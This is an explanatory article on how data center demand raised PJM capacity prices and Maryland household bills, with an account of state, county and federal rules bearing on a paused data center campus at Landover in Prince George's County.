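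Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's market, estimates that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, it estimates that they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, according to BTW Media. These figures depend on estimating what the auctions would have cost without data centers, which nobody can observe. But even if data centers added only half as much as estimated, they would still have added billions of dollars.

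### What a household pays

PJM does not publish a monthly capacity charge for a Prince George's household, but its prices allow a rough estimate. The charge depends on how much power a home draws when the whole grid is at its peak, usually on a hot afternoon. The Daily Record's ratio of 800 homes per megawatt gives an average draw of 1.25 kilowatts per home. The table uses an assumed peak draw of twice that, or 2.5 kilowatts. PJM's formula for the July auction converts this into 2.35 kilowatts of capacity, and the table applies the same conversion to every year.

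| Year of delivery (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Example household, per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $19 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $24 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $24 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $23 |
| 2028/29, without the price limit | $554.72 | $40 |

On these assumptions, the household now pays about $21 a month more for capacity than it did two years ago. In 2028/29, an apartment that draws 1.5 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $14 a month, and a house that draws 4 kilowatts would pay about $37.

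If the market monitor's 38 percent applies to this household, data centers account for almost $9 of the $23. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the $6.3 billion includes what data centers will pay for their own capacity. The same method gives an upper limit of about $500 over the four years from June 2025.

Bills follow auction prices only loosely. Suppliers often sign contracts in advance, which PJM says can protect customers from the auction price. The $28.92 price also applied to the grid as a whole, and PJM can set a higher price where power lines limit how much a local area can import. Even so, the auction held in 2024 led to projections that bills would rise by up to 24 percent starting in mid-2025, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025).

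Capacity prices explain only part of the increase in Maryland's bills. The Maryland Governor's Office said in December 2025, when Governor Wes Moore signed an energy order, that residential energy rates had risen 44 percent since 2020. Much of that increase came before capacity prices jumped in June 2025.

### What a county pause can change

PJM's July figures imply a peak demand of about 166,000 megawatts across the grid. At its maximum, the Landover campus would add half a percent to that peak. It would also have to buy its own capacity, which would cost about $91 million a year at the July price.

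If PJM had counted the whole campus in its July forecast and then removed it because of the pause, the shortfall would have shrunk from 6,831 megawatts to about 6,060. The price would almost certainly have stayed at $325, since it would have been far higher without the price limit. Households would have had a slightly more reliable grid but paid the same capacity charge.

The price limit covers four auctions, and PJM scheduled the fourth for December 2026. Unless regulators extend the limit a second time, extra demand will again be able to raise the price in later auctions. If the moratorium runs its full term, Lerner is unlikely to start building before 2029, so its campus would mainly affect those later auctions.

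A pause lowers regional demand only if the developer does not build elsewhere on the same grid. A company that gives up on Landover and builds in Virginia or Pennsylvania will need as much electricity there, and Prince George's households will still pay a share of the capacity cost. The county would avoid some local construction but lose the tax revenue. Pauses in many places at once could have more effect, because developers would have fewer alternatives and forecasters might expect fewer data centers to open.

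David Lapp, Maryland's People's Counsel, makes a case for delay that avoids this problem because it depends on when a data center connects and under which rules. Several of those rules are changing. On June 18, 2026, FERC gave grid operators 60 days to justify their terms for large customers or propose new ones, according to Octus. PJM also has a plan called "connect and manage," under which data centers could connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when supply ran short. WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* reported that data centers that did not bring their own supply might have to shut down on such days.

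Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, wants to go further and require new data centers to supply their own power, or else have PJM buy capacity for them in separate auctions with 15-year contracts, according to Utility Dive. Other customers would be much less exposed to the cost of data centers' demand. If regulators adopted something like this before Lerner connected to the grid, the delay would have saved households money even if Lerner eventually built the whole campus.

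### Maryland's rules for large customers

Maryland has started to set rules for the part of electricity bills it controls. A 2025 law, chapter 625, requires each electric company to propose a separate set of rates for very large customers, according to the Maryland General Assembly. In 2026 legislators introduced at least 17 data center bills and passed two, Ferris reported. One of the two, the Utility RELIEF Act, applies these rules to any customer that needs at least 25 megawatts. The earlier cutoff was 100, so the change brought in many more data centers.

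According to Conduit Street (2026), the blog of the Maryland Association of Counties, the act directs the Public Service Commission to consider the costs that large customers create, including some capacity and transmission costs, when it approves their rates. How much data centers pay will therefore depend on the commission's decisions, although Moore said that under the act "data centers will pay for the grid upgrades that they need." The act does not require developers to pay for roads or services that a host county has to provide.

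A voluntary program in the same act lets qualifying projects move ahead in the line to connect to the grid. The best-rated projects also get a decision on their state environmental permits within 12 months. Neither benefit requires local approval, so a developer could in principle get state priority for a data center that the county had paused.

The act also creates a registry of large customers. Developers must report how much power and water they need, what backup generators they plan, whether they control the site, and whether they have asked to connect the same project somewhere else. A developer looking for the fastest connection may apply in several places and build in only one. State Senator Katie Fry Hester calls the result "phantom load," and if forecasters count it as real, customers' bills could include the cost of capacity that nobody will use.

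The registry's starting date is unclear. Inside Climate News reported that it would take effect in January 2027, while Conduit Street gives July 1, 2027, as the commission's deadline for creating it. Perhaps the legal requirement begins in January and the registry must be running by July 1. Both dates fall within the two-year moratorium, so the Prince George's council could use the registry when it writes permanent rules, if it waits that long.

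### The tax exemption and the generator law

Until recently, Maryland mostly tried to attract data centers. Its 2020 exemption frees qualifying equipment from the state's 6 percent sales tax, saving an owner $60 million on every $1 billion of servers. Because operators replace servers every few years, the savings can continue long after construction ends.

In September 2026, Moore announced that he would work with legislators to repeal the exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). The legislature next meets in January 2027. Delegate Julie Palakovich Carr proposed a repeal in the 2026 session, but it did not pass. The governor's support improves the chances of repeal, though it might not affect companies that already have exemption certificates.

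Prince George's County's zoning code takes its definition of a qualified data center from the same law. If a repeal deleted that definition, a developer could argue that the county's restrictions no longer applied to anything, though the code's own description of a data center would probably keep them in force. The council can prevent this argument by writing a complete definition into the county code before the repeal takes effect.

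Repeal would not by itself end the county's separate property tax break, so Lerner could still seek that.

The 2024 law exempted data centers' backup generators from the Public Service Commission's review of power generation, which could involve hearings on a project. Data centers keep rows of these generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails. Moore's administration proposed the exemption. Developers still need air quality permits from the state environment department.

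At Landover, the generator law and the county's 2021 exemption from site plans each removed a review in which residents might have objected to the project. Both reviews were gone by the time the campaign began in 2025. The county has since restored its review, but neither the Utility RELIEF Act, as Conduit Street describes it, nor Moore's September order restores the commission's role.

### The state's impact study

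The legislature also ordered a study of the industry's effects on the environment, the power grid and the economy. Moore vetoed the bill in 2025. Legislators overrode the veto that December by a wide margin, The Banner reported. The law required the Department of Legislative Services to send its final report to the governor and the General Assembly by September 1, 2026, according to the Maryland General Assembly.

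It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Moore announced his data center policy three weeks later, but a local radio station and an environmental group did not mention the study or any findings in their accounts of the announcement. The study's results would be relevant to the unanswered questions about water that Wala Blegay raised in July.

### Governor Moore's order of September 2026

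The order Moore signed on September 23 does not pause or ban data centers. *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) describes a governor caught between an industry supported by labor and the environmentalists and community groups calling for regulation.

The order covers data centers of at least 25 megawatts that ask the state for permits, incentives or other support. The table follows the description in *Moore Signs Executive Order Setting New Rules for Maryland Data Centers* (Gibson, 2026) and adds what each part could mean for Landover.

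| Provision | What it does | What it could mean for Landover |
|---|---|---|
| State task force | Reviews data centers that seek state permits or support | Would review the campus if Lerner needed a state permit, such as one for generators |
| Five areas of review | Ratepayers and the grid, economic benefits, community input, the environment, and transparency | Would examine power supply, which the county's preliminary plan did not |
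| Public determination | Requires the task force to publish a finding on each project | Would give residents an official assessment to cite |
| Online dashboard | Lists proposed data centers with their expected power and water use | Could settle whether Lerner plans 500 or 820 megawatts |
| Local decision | Leaves final approval to local governments | Would not replace the county's review or end its pause |

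The environmental part of the order includes limits on water use, greenhouse gas emissions and polluted stormwater, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Governor Moore Issues Executive Order on Data Centers* (2026). Allison Colden, the group's Maryland director, called the order "a step in the right direction."

Neither account explains what happens to a project that gets a poor determination. If state agencies must refuse it permits, the task force could stop a data center that a county had approved. If they only have to consider the determination, the order mainly produces information. A determination also cannot expand an agency's legal authority, so a developer who met every legal standard for an air permit could challenge a refusal based only on the governor's criteria.

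Pennsylvania's governor took a firmer approach in August. His order requires developers to win local approval and make binding commitments before state agencies review their permits. In Maryland, a developer can seek state permits while the county is still deciding. That could save a project time, but the state may review data centers that never get local approval.

### Whether the state could override a county pause

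Counties get their land-use power from the General Assembly, so it could override a pause with a law that forbids moratoriums, limits their length, or requires counties to allow data centers in certain zones. The state already overrides local zoning for some energy projects. In *Board of County Commissioners of Washington County v. Perennial Solar* (2019), Maryland's highest court ruled that the Public Service Commission, not the county, had final authority over where a large solar power station could go.

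The Maryland General Assembly might begin with a planning requirement like the one in the *Data Center Planning and Transparency Act* (2026), which does not appear to have become law. The bill would have required every local government with at least 10,000 residents to adopt, by June 30, 2027, a plan for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, along with zoning to carry it out. Each plan had to identify places where data centers "may be desirable" and places to restrict them.

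The bill did not expressly forbid moratoriums, and it let counties prohibit data centers in some locations. But Prince George's would have had to write its rules a year before its moratorium was due to expire, and those rules might have ended the moratorium. The bill would also have withheld the state sales tax exemption from the owner of a large data center until the local government had adopted its plan and zoning. This would have given counties a reason to cooperate with the industry, or at least given the industry a reason to press them.

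For now, state leaders are not trying to override the counties. Moore told county officials in August that local governments should have the final say, and his order was consistent with that. He or a later governor could change this policy, though no governor could rewrite county zoning by executive order. South Dakota has put the principle into law with a March 2026 statute that preserves local governments' authority to limit or prohibit data centers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

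### The federal push to build faster

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and to make suitable federal land available for them. The administration argues that the United States must build them quickly to lead the world in AI, and that its economy and national security depend on that lead.

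The order deals with federal permits and does not displace county zoning. A second order, in December 2025, called for legislation to override many state AI laws, but not those on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Congress could probably go further under its power over interstate commerce. FERC has narrower authority. It can change how data centers connect to the grid and what they pay, but it cannot issue the county building permit that Lerner needs.

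The kind of national rules Oriadha wants could make data centers pay more of their own costs, as FERC's June orders might. But a Congress that shared the administration's priorities could also use national rules to limit local pauses like hers.

Federal land is the clearest gap in the county's authority. Counties generally cannot enforce zoning against the federal government on its own land, and Prince George's contains large federal properties, including Joint Base Andrews and the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center. The moratorium would probably not stop a federal agency from building a data center there. The old Landover Mall site is private land, so Lerner would still need the county's approval.
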